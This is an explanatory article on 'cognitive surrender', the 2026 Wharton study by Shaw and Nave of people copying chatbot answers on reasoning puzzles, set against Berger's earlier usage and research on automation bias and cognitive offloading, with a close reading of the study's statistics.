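# Cognitive surrender: the 2026 Wharton study of reliance on AI and the evidence around it

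## Where the term came from and how it became news

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Steven Shaw, a postdoctoral researcher, and Gideon Nave, an associate professor of marketing, gave the term this meaning at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced it as part of a wider theory that treats AI as a third system of human thinking, "System 3", and tested for it in three experiments with 1,372 people.

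In the first experiment, 359 people worked through seven short reasoning problems in a laboratory. Of these, 121 had no chatbot and 238 could choose to consult one. The experimenters had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some problems and a tempting wrong answer on others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it when it was wrong gave its answer about 80% of the time. Average confidence was also higher with the chatbot, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 without it.

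Shaw and Nave posted *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* on 11 January 2026 on SSRN, a server where social scientists share papers before journal publication. The paper also appeared on PsyArXiv, a similar server for psychology, with the same abstract and figures. Most of the press coverage dates from April onwards, with another round of stories in June. Readers who came across the phrase "cognitive surrender" that summer could easily have taken it for a new finding, but the paper was already five months old. The phrase itself was much older than the paper.

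### Peter Berger and the theologians

The sociologist of religion Peter Berger was writing about "cognitive surrender" in the 1970s. He was concerned with what happens to religious belief when the surrounding society stops sharing it. Bitton (2021), writing in *The BEST* about Berger's 1969 book *A Rumor of Angels*, explains that people who still believe in the supernatural become a "cognitive minority" in a modern Western society. Theologians feel this more than most because they want the respect of academics and intellectuals.

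A believer under that pressure can bargain, giving up some claims and keeping others, or can give up all of them while keeping the vocabulary. *Secular Theology and the Rejection of the Supernatural* (Berger, 1977) calls the second course reductionism, in which theologians translate all of their tradition's contents into language that no longer clashes with a secular view of the world. Berger wrote that cognitive surrender is "at the core of the reductionist procedure". One of the article's examples is the theologian Schubert Ogden, who wrote of faith's promise of "endless life" and three pages later added that this promise does not include personal survival after death.

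Berger traced the analysis back to *A Rumor of Angels* and the earlier *The Sacred Canopy* (1967). The Gifford Archives quote a passage, apparently from *A Rumor of Angels*, that contains the similar term "theological surrender" and an argument that the surrender defeats itself. If a church offers only psychotherapy or liberal politics in a Christian package, people can get those elsewhere without the package.

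The two meanings are therefore very different. Berger's theologians surrendered to a whole society's picture of reality, over years, in scholarly books, and after much deliberate thought. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments surrendered, if that is the right word, to one answer on one problem, and they are accused of hardly thinking at all. Still, Berger complained that Ogden judged everything else by the secular outlook and never questioned the outlook itself, and a person who copies a chatbot's answer without examining it does something similar on a very small scale. Nothing suggests that Shaw and Nave had this similarity in mind, and Berger does not appear in their references.

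Langdon Gilkey, another of the theologians whom Berger had criticised, objected to the older usage. In Gilkey, Ogden and Tracy's *Responses to Peter Berger* (1978), he placed "cognitive surrender" among "vague phrases that are more emotive and polemical than precise". He complained partly that Berger had misread the books, but he also objected to the phrase itself, which is a judgment on someone's thinking that doesn't specify what would count as evidence. Shaw and Nave's version is better in this respect because it includes something that can be counted.

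Gizmodo's *'Cognitive Surrender' Is a New and Useful Term*, one of the few news reports to mention Berger, dates the religious usage to the 1990s and defines it as giving up faith in God to relieve cognitive dissonance. The 1977 article predates that, and the theologians it describes had not given up their faith, at least by their own account, though Berger argued that they had kept only its name and lost its content.

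### Fast thinking, slow thinking, and a bat and a ball

The title of the Wharton paper plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman brought dual-process theory to a general audience. These theories divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and it produces an answer before a person has really started looking for one. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. In Jonathan Evans's 2006 version, one of several that Shaw and Nave review, people rely on fast thinking by default. Only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure do they use slow thinking to confirm or override the first answer.

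Some psychologists do not accept the division. Shaw and Nave concede that it is simplistic and cite several critics, among them Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on common principles. This criticism matters more for the theory than for the experiments. If the distinction between the first two systems is doubtful, adding a third system to them is doubtful too. The experiments only require problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong and further thought tends to help.

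The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of such problems. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out how much the ball costs.

The ball costs five cents, though most people immediately think of ten. If it cost ten cents, the bat would cost a dollar more, $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00 and the two together cost 2*x* + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives *x* = 0.05. The algebra is easy for most adults, but people don't stop to check because ten cents already feels like a finished answer.

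Gizmodo explained the test to its readers with another familiar question. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do a hundred machines take to make a hundred? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes and all hundred work at the same time. The pattern of the numbers makes it easy to answer a hundred minutes instead.

Shaw and Nave adapted seven problems of this type and had people type in their answers instead of choosing from a list. Each problem had one correct answer and one known, tempting wrong one, which made the test convenient for an experiment on chatbots. The experimenters had the chatbot give the correct answer on *accurate trials* and the tempting one on *faulty trials*, where it stated the answer confidently and added a short explanation. The chatbot's errors were therefore equivalent to "ten cents", a mistake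 that many people would make unaided.

### From preprint to headlines

Wharton publicised the work first. By mid-March Shaw and Nave had appeared on the podcast of Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, where they discussed much more than their data. Nave compared critical thinking to a muscle and worried that humans "as a species" might lose their capacity to think, much as air conditioning and other comforts have made people lose physical abilities. Nave called the paper's proposal provocative and said not everybody would favour it. Shaw was more interested in when handing over one's thinking to AI might be a good idea.

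Wider press coverage began in April. On 3 April, Kyle Orland of the technology site Ars Technica published *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Orland applied the term to users who routinely hand over critical thinking to a machine that seems all-knowing. This changes the meaning slightly, because in the experiments the term applies to a single consultation rather than to a person. The same participant could copy a wrong answer on one problem and reject one on the next.

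Gizmodo followed with a headline that called the phrase a useful term for how AI "melts brains". It described a test given to 1,372 people, all with access to a chatbot, and reported that people followed the chatbot's advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Those two rates come from the first experiment alone, in which 238 people had the chatbot, while 1,372 is the total for all three experiments plus a small online sample. Gizmodo also warned readers about psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings have failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments.

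Specialist audiences picked up the phrase within weeks. Shaw and Nave joined a conference call on 7 April, which The Capitol Forum published as *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). On 13 April the psychology podcast You Are Not So Smart used the term in an episode title, *How to maintain your critical thinking and avoid cognitive surrender* (2026). The psychology news site PsyPost published the fullest of the spring reports on 30 April, Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026). Dolan described each of the three experiments and obtained new comments from Shaw, who called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. Shaw added that surrender can be adaptive and that using AI is not irrational. This qualification is also in the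 paper, but most headlines left it out.

In May, Wharton Executive Education (2026) presented the theory to managers, and the software engineer Addy Osmani applied it to programmers who approve an AI agent's code without really reading it. In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani (2026) reported that people accepted wrong answers 73% of the time, while Gizmodo reported 80%. Both figures come from the Wharton paper. The 73% figure covers all trials across the three experiments in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, including trials in which the experimenters paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right. The 80% figure comes from the first experiment, which included neither the payments nor the feedback.

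In June, the coverage turned to private life. Business Insider reported on people who ask chatbots about their jobs and relationships, and on 20 June The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender' to describe what happens* discussed that report alongside the Wharton findings and Moot, an app in which AI characters vote on a user's decisions. The Next Web correctly dated the study to January, but it also attributed to Shaw and Nave the argument that System 3 gradually weakens the other two systems through disuse. Nave's remarks about muscles come close to that argument, but the experiments don't support it, because each person took part in a single session. Shaw and Nave list the effects of repeated use among the questions they leave open.

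By autumn, articles about thinking with AI were using other terms. In September Cornelia Walther, a senior fellow at Wharton whom Business Insider had interviewed in June, published *Is Overreliance on AI Causing Agency Decay?* (2026). Her *When AI Makes Unacceptable Decisions Feel Normal* (2026), on how AI use can shape a person's judgment, followed on 3 November. On 11 November New Scientist covered a book by Eric So, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the summary in MIT News' *Are we outsourcing our thinking to AI*, So uses the term "cognitive atrophy" for a deterioration of the ability to think independently. On 1 December Fortune published *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I'd invented something new* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Tessa Forshaw, about using AI without letting it do one's thinking.

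None of these four pieces has "cognitive surrender" in its headline or summary, and they are better read as pieces on related subjects than as coverage of the Wharton study. Claims about atrophy and decay concern changes over months or years, while Shaw and Nave measured surrender in the minute or so it takes to answer a puzzle. Someone could surrender often without losing ability, or lose ability by delegating carefully and sensibly, so evidence of surrender is not necessarily evidence of lost ability, or vice versa.

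### Points, percent and odds

Several news outlets, including Gizmodo and The Next Web, wrote that people with the chatbot were 11.7% more confident. Confidence actually rose by 11.7 percentage points, from 65.3 to 77.0, which is an increase of about 18% relative to the starting value. The mistake makes the effect look smaller than it was. The difference between points and percent is larger for accuracy, which rose from 45.8% to 71.0%, an increase of 25 percentage points, or 55%.

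Odds ratios are easier to misread, and much of the Wharton evidence is reported that way. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 80 of 100 people solve a puzzle with a hint and 50 of 100 solve it without one. The odds are 80 to 20 with the hint, which is 4, and 50 to 50 without it, which is 1, so the odds ratio is 4. But people with the hint were 1.6 times as likely to succeed, not four times, because 80 is 1.6 times 50. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the odds went down.

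In the first experiment, the odds of a right answer were 71.0 to 29.0, or about 2.4, with a correct chatbot and 31.5 to 68.5, or about 0.46, with a faulty one. The ratio between them is a little over 5, but Shaw and Nave report about 14. Most of the gap probably comes from their statistical model, which accounts for differences in people's skill at these puzzles and in the puzzles' difficulty. The model estimates how far the odds shift for a given person on a given puzzle, and a ratio of that kind is usually further from 1 than one computed from overall percentages.

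Both figures are legitimate, but neither measures how many more problems people solved. Shaw and Nave are loose about this in one place, where they summarise all three experiments by writing that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right. That number is an odds ratio of 16.07. It can't be a ratio of accuracies, because sixteen times an accuracy of 31.5% would be 504%. In the first experiment, people solved about two and a quarter times as many problems with a correct chatbot as with a faulty one.

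## How cognitive surrender differs from cognitive offloading and automation bias

Cognitive surrender overlaps with two older terms from psychology. Cognitive offloading means handing a limited task to a tool while staying in charge of the reasoning, as when someone sets a phone alarm instead of trying to remember an appointment. Automation bias refers to the errors people make when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss something the aid failed to flag. Shaw and Nave argue that neither idea accounts for what people do with generative AI, and they propose Tri-System Theory to explain what is missing.

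### Tri-System Theory and its six routes

Dual-process theories place both System 1 and System 2 inside the head. Shaw and Nave call this the "brain-bound cognition assumption" and think it no longer fits people who consult software before or while they reason. They add System 3, which is reasoning that AI does outside the brain. Their Tri-System Theory describes how the three systems together produce a judgment.

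Four properties define System 3. It is external, meaning that it runs on computers and nobody can observe its workings by introspection. It is automated, because algorithms do the recognising, predicting and summarising. It is data-driven, so its accuracy reflects its training data, including any gaps and biases. It is also dynamic, responding in real time to what users and their surroundings supply.

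A lot of software has these properties. A satellite navigation app arguably has all four, since it runs outside the head, computes directions automatically, depends on map and traffic data, and adjusts when the driver misses a turn. Yet Shaw and Nave use GPS navigation as an example of ordinary offloading. The properties describe the tool, so they aren't enough to tell whether the person using it is offloading or surrendering. In the theory, that depends on the *route*, the order in which the systems act between a question and a response.

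Suppose someone is choosing between two 24-month phone contracts. One costs $20 a month plus $240 for the phone, and the other costs $28 a month with the phone included. The $28 contract is cheaper overall, at 24 × 28 = $672, although the $20 contract looks cheaper until the phone is added, which brings it to 24 × 20 + 240 = $720.

Two of the six routes involve no AI. On the *intuition* route, the buyer sees that 20 is less than 28 and signs the $20 contract. On the *deliberation* route, the buyer suspects something is off, perhaps the $240, and uses System 2 to do the sums.

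In *cognitive offloading*, the buyer thinks both before and after using System 3. The buyer works out that the 24-month total is what matters, asks a chatbot for the two totals, and checks them. If the chatbot puts the $20 contract at $480, the buyer sees that this leaves out the price of the phone and adds it.

On the *cognitive surrender* route, System 1 is briefly involved and System 2 not at all. The buyer glances at the offers, asks the chatbot which is cheaper, reads that the $20 contract is cheaper by $192, and signs it. System 1 may be involved again at the end, for instance if the answer feels right, but the buyer doesn't check the answer and now regards the conclusion as their own.

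*Autopilot* goes further, with the buyer pasting both offers into the chatbot unread and signing whichever one it recommends. Shaw and Nave say this route bypasses the brain completely. But the buyer still has to type a request and read the reply, so autopilot looks more like an extreme form of surrender than a separate process.

The sixth entry, *recursive or hybrid routes*, covers several patterns. The buyer might do the sums before accepting or rejecting the chatbot's answer, or might sign first and find reasons afterwards. After years of this, the buyer's own hunches about prices might start to resemble a chatbot's answers.

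Most of this scheme is still untested. The editor Jim Shimabukuro, who published a critique of the paper on 1 May 2026 that he wrote with the help of the chatbot Claude, counts only two of the six routes as tested. He also points out that the experiments could not have isolated autopilot. Cognitive Reflection Test problems bring a wrong answer to mind almost at once, so people have usually used System 1 before they open the chatbot.

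The paper's definitions of surrender are also somewhat inconsistent. The abstract, with its phrase "minimal scrutiny", describes something a person does on one occasion. The paper later defines surrender as a "behavioral and motivational tendency" to defer judgment, effort and responsibility to System 3, and then as a "broader disposition of epistemic dependence". A tendency or disposition is a trait of a person, so journalists who wrote about surrender as a habit of certain users could have found some support in the paper, although the experiments fit the abstract's narrower meaning better.

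Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice, for example when assessing risks or working with a lot of data. The buyer who copies a chatbot's answer may be acting sensibly if the chatbot is usually right about phone contracts.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Research on automation bias grew out of aviation. Airlines and regulators had automated much of flying to reduce human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the new equipment was causing new errors. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other available information,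 or despite information that contradicts it.

In one of the five studies, now a classic, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

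The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today (2000) reported on the version that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in a journal in 1999. It said that students missed 41% of unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and that their error rate was 65% when the aid gave wrong instructions.

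The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time when it gave an instruction, but it was right 94% of the time. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid itself handled 88 of the 100 correctly, so the students who had it did about as well as it did. In the Wharton experiments, too, people's accuracy depended on the chatbot's.

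Skitka then asked why people follow wrong instructions. They might look at the gauges and decide that the computer knows better, or they might never look. In three further studies, students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor. They saw the computer's recommendation next to the gauges' reading and were told how reliable each was. The preference for the computer disappeared. In the reactor study, the average choice was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Skitka concluded that people fail to seek out the other evidence rather than discount it. The support for this conclusion is indirect, because choosing between two printed recommendations is easier than flying and monitoring at the same time, but the conclusion fits the simulator results.

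Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely when they have other tasks to do. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs in novices and experts alike, and simple practice does not overcome it.

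### Cognitive offloading and the price of a reminder

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to change what a task requires, so that it takes less mental effort. Later researchers often cite this definition. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and programming a phone to give a reminder.

Experiments in this field often treat offloading as a choice with a drawback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) had people drag numbered circles in numerical order to the bottom of a box on a screen. Six circles were visible at a time, and a new one appeared whenever one left, up to a total of fifteen. Five of the circles appeared in a different colour for two seconds before turning yellow like the rest. The colour showed which side of the box the circle had to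 go to when its turn came. A participant could memorise that circle 7 goes to the left, or immediately move it close to the left edge as a reminder.

Each coloured circle moved correctly from memory earned 10 points. With reminders it earned fewer, and the number changed from trial to trial. Ngai and Gilbert could therefore calculate when offloading was worthwhile for each person. Someone who gets 60% right from memory earns an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points per circle. If that person gets everything right with reminders, reminders are worth using only when they earn more than 6 points per circle. Choosing them at 4 points loses an average of 2 points per circle, or 10 over the five coloured circles in a trial.

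Ngai and Gilbert report that in earlier studies, people playing this game consistently used reminders too often. Low confidence is part of the reason, since people who doubt their memory set more reminders, even when their confidence has no relation to how well they remember. In Ngai and Gilbert's two experiments, with 164 and 416 participants, people made choices closer to the best strategy after five practice rounds in which they predicted their score and then saw the real one. Predicting without feedback did not help.

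People offload for roughly the right reasons, however, even though they misjudge how much offloading they need. The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes experiments in which people set more reminders when they had more to remember or when something interrupted them, which are the conditions in which memory is worse. Shaw and Nave call offloading "strategic", which fairly describes what people are trying to do but overstates how well they do it.

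### What an observer could measure

The table compares the three ideas by what the person gives up, whether they still do any checking, and what an observer could record. It uses Shaw and Nave's narrow sense of offloading.

| | What the person hands over | Does the person still check? | What an observer could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | A limited task, such as remembering a time or adding up a bill | Yes, at least enough to fit the result into their own reasoning | How often people use the tool, and whether they would do better without it |
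| Automation bias | Watching for problems, or deciding how to respond to them | Too little, although other evidence is often within reach | Problems missed when the aid is silent, and wrong advice followed |
| Cognitive surrender | The judgment itself | Hardly or not at all | Follow and override rates, confidence, and the length of any justification |

The theory depends mostly on the "check" column, which is also the hardest to observe. If the chatbot's sums were right, a buyer who checked them and a buyer who did not will sign the same contract. Osmani, writing about programmers who accept AI-generated code, says that sensible acceptance and surrender "feel identical from the inside". If that is true, asking people which they did would not help much either.

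Shaw and Nave predict four signs of surrender: accepting advice without critical analysis, low override rates, shorter justifications, and high confidence even in wrong answers. Their main measures include override rates and confidence but not justifications. They sort consultations by the final answer, counting a copied wrong answer as surrender and a correct answer that contradicts the chatbot's advice as offloading.

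A stricter method in automation bias research is to ask for the person's own answer first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, adopts a 2012 proposal to count only cases in which a wrong recommendation overturns a person's correct initial judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also recorded an initial answer when it compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. It counted automation bias when people switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one, which happened in 9.0% of cases among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. These rates are far below the 80% from the first Wharton experiment, but the tasks and counting methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The Wharton rate includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, while a count of switches excludes them.

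### Is it automation bias with a chatbot?

Shaw and Nave give two main reasons for a new term. They argue that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people "stop deliberative thinking altogether". They also distinguish surrender from offloading, in which people use a tool to aid their own reasoning rather than give it up. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave illustrates offloading with a calculator, which does "a specific math task while human reasoning stays in charge". Nave says that in surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it without recognising that this has happened. Shaw adds that the distinction "didn't have a name before this paper".

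Hardly anyone checks a calculator, so the absence of checking can't be all that separates surrender from offloading. If the buyer in the phone example multiplies 28 by 24 on a calculator and writes down 672, nobody has verified the multiplication. The buyer controls the reasoning only by deciding what to multiply and what to do with the result. The difference must also depend on how much of the problem the person has handed over, which depends on where the problem begins and ends. In the Wharton experiments each puzzle was the whole task, so accepting the chatbot's answer meant handing over everything. In ordinary life the same question might be one small part of a larger decision, such as whether to move house, which the person is still thinking about carefully.

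The experiments also don't clearly meet Nave's condition that people don't recognise the transfer. Participants had to open the chatbot, ask it a question and type in the answer themselves, so they presumably knew where the answer came from. They may still have failed to notice that they had stopped thinking, but the experiments did not test that.

Shaw and Nave get a sharp contrast between surrender and offloading partly by using "offloading" more narrowly than Risko and Gilbert, who defined it in 2016. The 2016 definition requires only that an action reduce mental effort, not that the person supervise the result, so it covers copying a chatbot's answer. On this view, surrender is a careless kind of offloading. Later research in that tradition also uses the term broadly. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, including Risko, 2026) treats reliance on AI as offloading that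 can impede the learning of skills and lead existing ones to decay, depending on how people use it. Risko told Time (2026) that offloading to AI was "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

The overlap with automation bias is larger still. Skitka's definition of a commission error already includes failure to verify, and the studies with stated reliabilities also point to this failure as the cause. Aviation Today lists the explanations that Skitka and colleagues offered: people take the path of least mental effort, work less hard when they share a task, feel less responsible for it, and conform to what looks like an authority. Shaw and Nave include three of these four in slightly different words when they write of people deferring effort and responsibility to an AI whose fluent answers they treat as authoritative. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) evidently see no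 need to separate the ideas. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* uses a phrase very similar to Shaw and Nave's, but describes it as harmless offloading that has gone wrong and produces "severe automation bias".

Shimabukuro's main objection is that Shaw and Nave assert that cognitive surrender differs from automation bias without showing it, because they never derive a prediction that follows from only one of the two theories. This seems right. If people copied the same wrong answers just as often from a printed answer key, or from a person who sounded sure, it would be hard to see what System 3 adds to the explanation. The Wharton experiments didn't test this, because all the advice came from a chatbot.

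Two differences remain. In the cockpit studies, the correct information was on the screen, and people only had to look at it. Someone solving a reasoning puzzle can check the chatbot only by working the problem out. Giving up on reasoning isn't quite the same as failing to read an instrument, although the pathology study shows that research on automation bias now extends well beyond instrument reading.

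The more important difference is that automation bias occurs only when the advice is wrong. Someone who accepts a hundred right answers without thinking has shown no automation bias, but has surrendered each time by Shaw and Nave's definition. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people who manage diabetes with computing systems, similarly distinguishes automation bias from "cognitive disengagement", in which people do less interpreting, verifying and questioning of their own accord. It notes that this can happen even when the system is reliable and relying on it is appropriate. This difference is probably the best reason to treat surrender as a separate concept. But the main sign of surrender in the Wharton study is that people accepted wrong answers, which automation bias also predicts.

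### Does a tool deserve to be called a system of thought?

A psychologist could accept the concept of surrender and still reject System 3. Shaw and Nave base the larger claim on their view that AI generates explanations and options instead of just storing information, responds to the user, and can replace intuition or deliberation altogether. They call it "a functional cognitive agent" and insist that they don't mean this as a metaphor. On the Knowledge at Wharton podcast, Shaw argued that AI has changed how people can make decisions so dramatically that many older models in cognitive science, psychology and marketing need updating.

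They also complain that dual-process theories do not address "dynamic delegation", the moment-to-moment decision to trust an AI, override it or surrender to it. That may be true, but research on offloading does address it. Ngai and Gilbert's circle-dragging game models this kind of decision and includes a formula for when delegating is the right choice. Tri-System Theory has no equivalent formula. It names the routes a person might take but gives no rule for predicting which one they will take.

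Reliance on AI also doesn't obviously require a third system. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI that appeared in the same month as the Wharton paper, explains it with Systems 1 and 2 alone. In this account, people avoid the effort of System 2 thinking when they can. Each time a student gives a problem to AI and gets a plausible answer, the habit grows stronger, until turning to AI is itself a fast System 1 response. Trust speeds this up. The account treats AI as a tool people use out of habit, not as part of how they think. This is also a hypothesis, and it doesn't rule out the Wharton theory, but it explains much of the same behaviour without adding a third system.

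Before Shaw and Nave called AI "System 3", Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024 for treating human–AI interaction as "System 0". Xu and colleagues summarise System 0 as a layer of computation outside the brain that processes large amounts of data in advance and so supports both intuition and analysis. System 0 comes before those two and shapes what they work with, while System 3 works alongside them and can deliver the final answer itself. In the phone example, System 0 might be the search engine that selected those two contracts from fifty, and System 3 the chatbot that chose between them. System 0 is better suited to describing influence that people never notice, because people don't surrender to a search ranking in the way they surrender to an answer. System 3 is easier to test, since a person either consults the chatbot or doesn't.

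An older philosophical argument partly supports both proposals. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an external object can be part of a person's mind if it does the job that an internal process would otherwise do. Their example was a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook in place of memory. Shaw and Nave name this view as a predecessor and refer readers to an appendix on related ideas, so Shimabukuro's objection that they never engage with it is a little harsh. But they don't explain in the main text why the view is insufficient.

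The comparison also makes the word "surrender" questionable. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of the man's mind partly because he automatically believes what it says, as other people believe their memories. By that standard, accepting a chatbot's answer without question would be some evidence that the chatbot had become part of the user's own thinking. Shaw and Nave take the same behaviour as a sign that the user has stopped thinking and something else has taken over. Their description of AI use as giving up one's own judgment is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI is a third system of human cognition.

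In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest a more modest term, "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and limits. They want a term that acknowledges what such systems can do without implying human-like intentions or responsibility, because descriptions affect the roles that people let these systems occupy. Shaw and Nave's "functional cognitive agent" is close to this, but they also call AI a "co-agent in reasoning" and ask what happens when "minds not our own" shape people's judgments. Their experiments only required the chatbot to supply an answer and a short explanation, which it could do without having a mind.

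## The first Wharton experiment: following a chatbot's wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, some participants worked on a set of puzzles with access to a chatbot that was right about some of them and wrong about others, and the rest worked on the same puzzles without a chatbot. If people adopt a chatbot's answers with minimal scrutiny, their accuracy should rise and fall with the chatbot's, whereas its mistakes should do little harm if they check what it tells them.

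### Seven puzzles in a private cubicle

A laboratory affiliated with the university recruited 359 people, who each solved the seven CRT problems at a computer in a private cubicle. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to a plain version of the survey and 238 to a version with a chat window, where they could consult ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot group was about twice as large, presumably because the researchers would later split its answers into accurate and faulty trials.

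Participants faced problems like this one from the original test: a patch of lily pads on a lake doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover the whole lake. How long does it take to cover half? The right answer is 47 days, because a patch that doubles every day covers half the lake one day before it covers all of it. The tempting answer is 24 days, half of 48.

A participant with the chatbot who gets a puzzle like this one can type 24 immediately, work the problem out, or ask ChatGPT. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw recalled telling people that they could use ChatGPT but didn't have to. They could ask it as much as they liked, even about unrelated topics. On The Capitol Forum's call, Shaw gave Winston Churchill and Pokémon cards as examples.

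ChatGPT behaved normally on all such topics. It followed hidden instructions only when someone asked about the puzzle on the screen. It then gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. For the lily pads, it might answer 47 and point out that the last doubling takes the patch from half the lake to all of it, or it might answer 24 and explain, just as confidently, that half the area needs half the days. The participant then entered any answer they liked and moved on to the next puzzle, for which the software again chose at random whether ChatGPT would give the right or wrong answer.

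On average, the chatbot was therefore wrong about three or four of a person's seven puzzles. Participants did not know it had been tampered with until the researchers debriefed them afterwards. By contrast, the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit had been warned that their computerised aid could be wrong. After the last puzzle, people rated their overall confidence, filled in questionnaires about their trust in AI and their thinking style, and took a two-minute intelligence test.

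The CRT is harder to use now that it is famous. According to *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 44% of a community sample of 2,272 people had already done the test or something similar, and those people scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Someone who remembers that the answer to the lily pad problem is 47 would spot a chatbot's wrong answer immediately, without working through the problem. Shaw and Nave adapted their problems from a 2022 paper by Nave and D. A. Manfredi, who had reworded the questions to get around this. Rewording probably helps less with people who remember the trick as well as the number.

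### How often people asked, and what they did with the answer

People opened the chatbot on 54.4% of accurate trials and 52.8% of faulty ones. The rates should be similar, because nobody could know what the chatbot would answer before asking it.

After consulting the chatbot, people gave its answer on 92.7% of accurate trials and 79.8% of faulty trials (the follow rates). They gave a different answer on the other 7.3% and 20.2% (the override rates).

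People were thus nearly three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, which suggests that at least some of them compared the chatbot's answers with their own ideas. But they still accepted four in five wrong answers, so this checking was either limited or not very effective. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that it was "pretty shocking" how readily people surrendered.

On The Capitol Forum's call, Shaw argued that a little verification would have been enough to tell whether the chatbot was right. The arithmetic for checking the answer of 24 days is easy, since a lake half covered on day 24 would be fully covered on day 25. But the puzzles are designed so that many people don't think to check, and even the people with no chatbot got more than half of them wrong.

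### What the 80% is a percentage of

The figure that made the study famous, 79.8% or "80%", covers only the trials in which the chatbot was set up to be wrong and the person consulted it. The 238 people with the chatbot worked on seven problems each, for a total of 1,666 trials. On about half of these, or some 830, the chatbot had instructions to give a wrong answer. People opened it on 52.8% of those faulty trials, or about 440, and went on to give its wrong answer in about 350 of them.

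People opened the chatbot in 52.8% of faulty trials and gave its wrong answer in 79.8% of those. The 79.8% is therefore not the share of people who surrendered or the share of all faulty trials. About 42% of all faulty trials (0.528 × 0.798) ended with someone consulting the chatbot and giving its wrong answer, and some of those people would have made the same mistake alone. The table applies the same multiplication to every outcome.

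| Out of every 100 trials | Accurate trials | Faulty trials |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not open the chatbot | 46 | 47 |
| The person opened it and gave its answer | 50 | 42 |
| The person opened it and gave a different answer | 4 | 11 |

On faulty trials, the most common outcome was that the person never asked the chatbot. The 80% is still the relevant figure for how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answer once they have read it. But 42% is closer to how often a chatbot's mistake becomes a person's answer when the chatbot is merely available.

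The 80% follow rate also depends on who chose to consult the chatbot and on which puzzles. People with more trust in AI opened it more often, and people presumably asked more about puzzles they found hard. If the experimenters had made everyone read the chatbot's answer to every puzzle, the rate would also have included the sceptics and the people who already knew the solution, and it might well have been lower.

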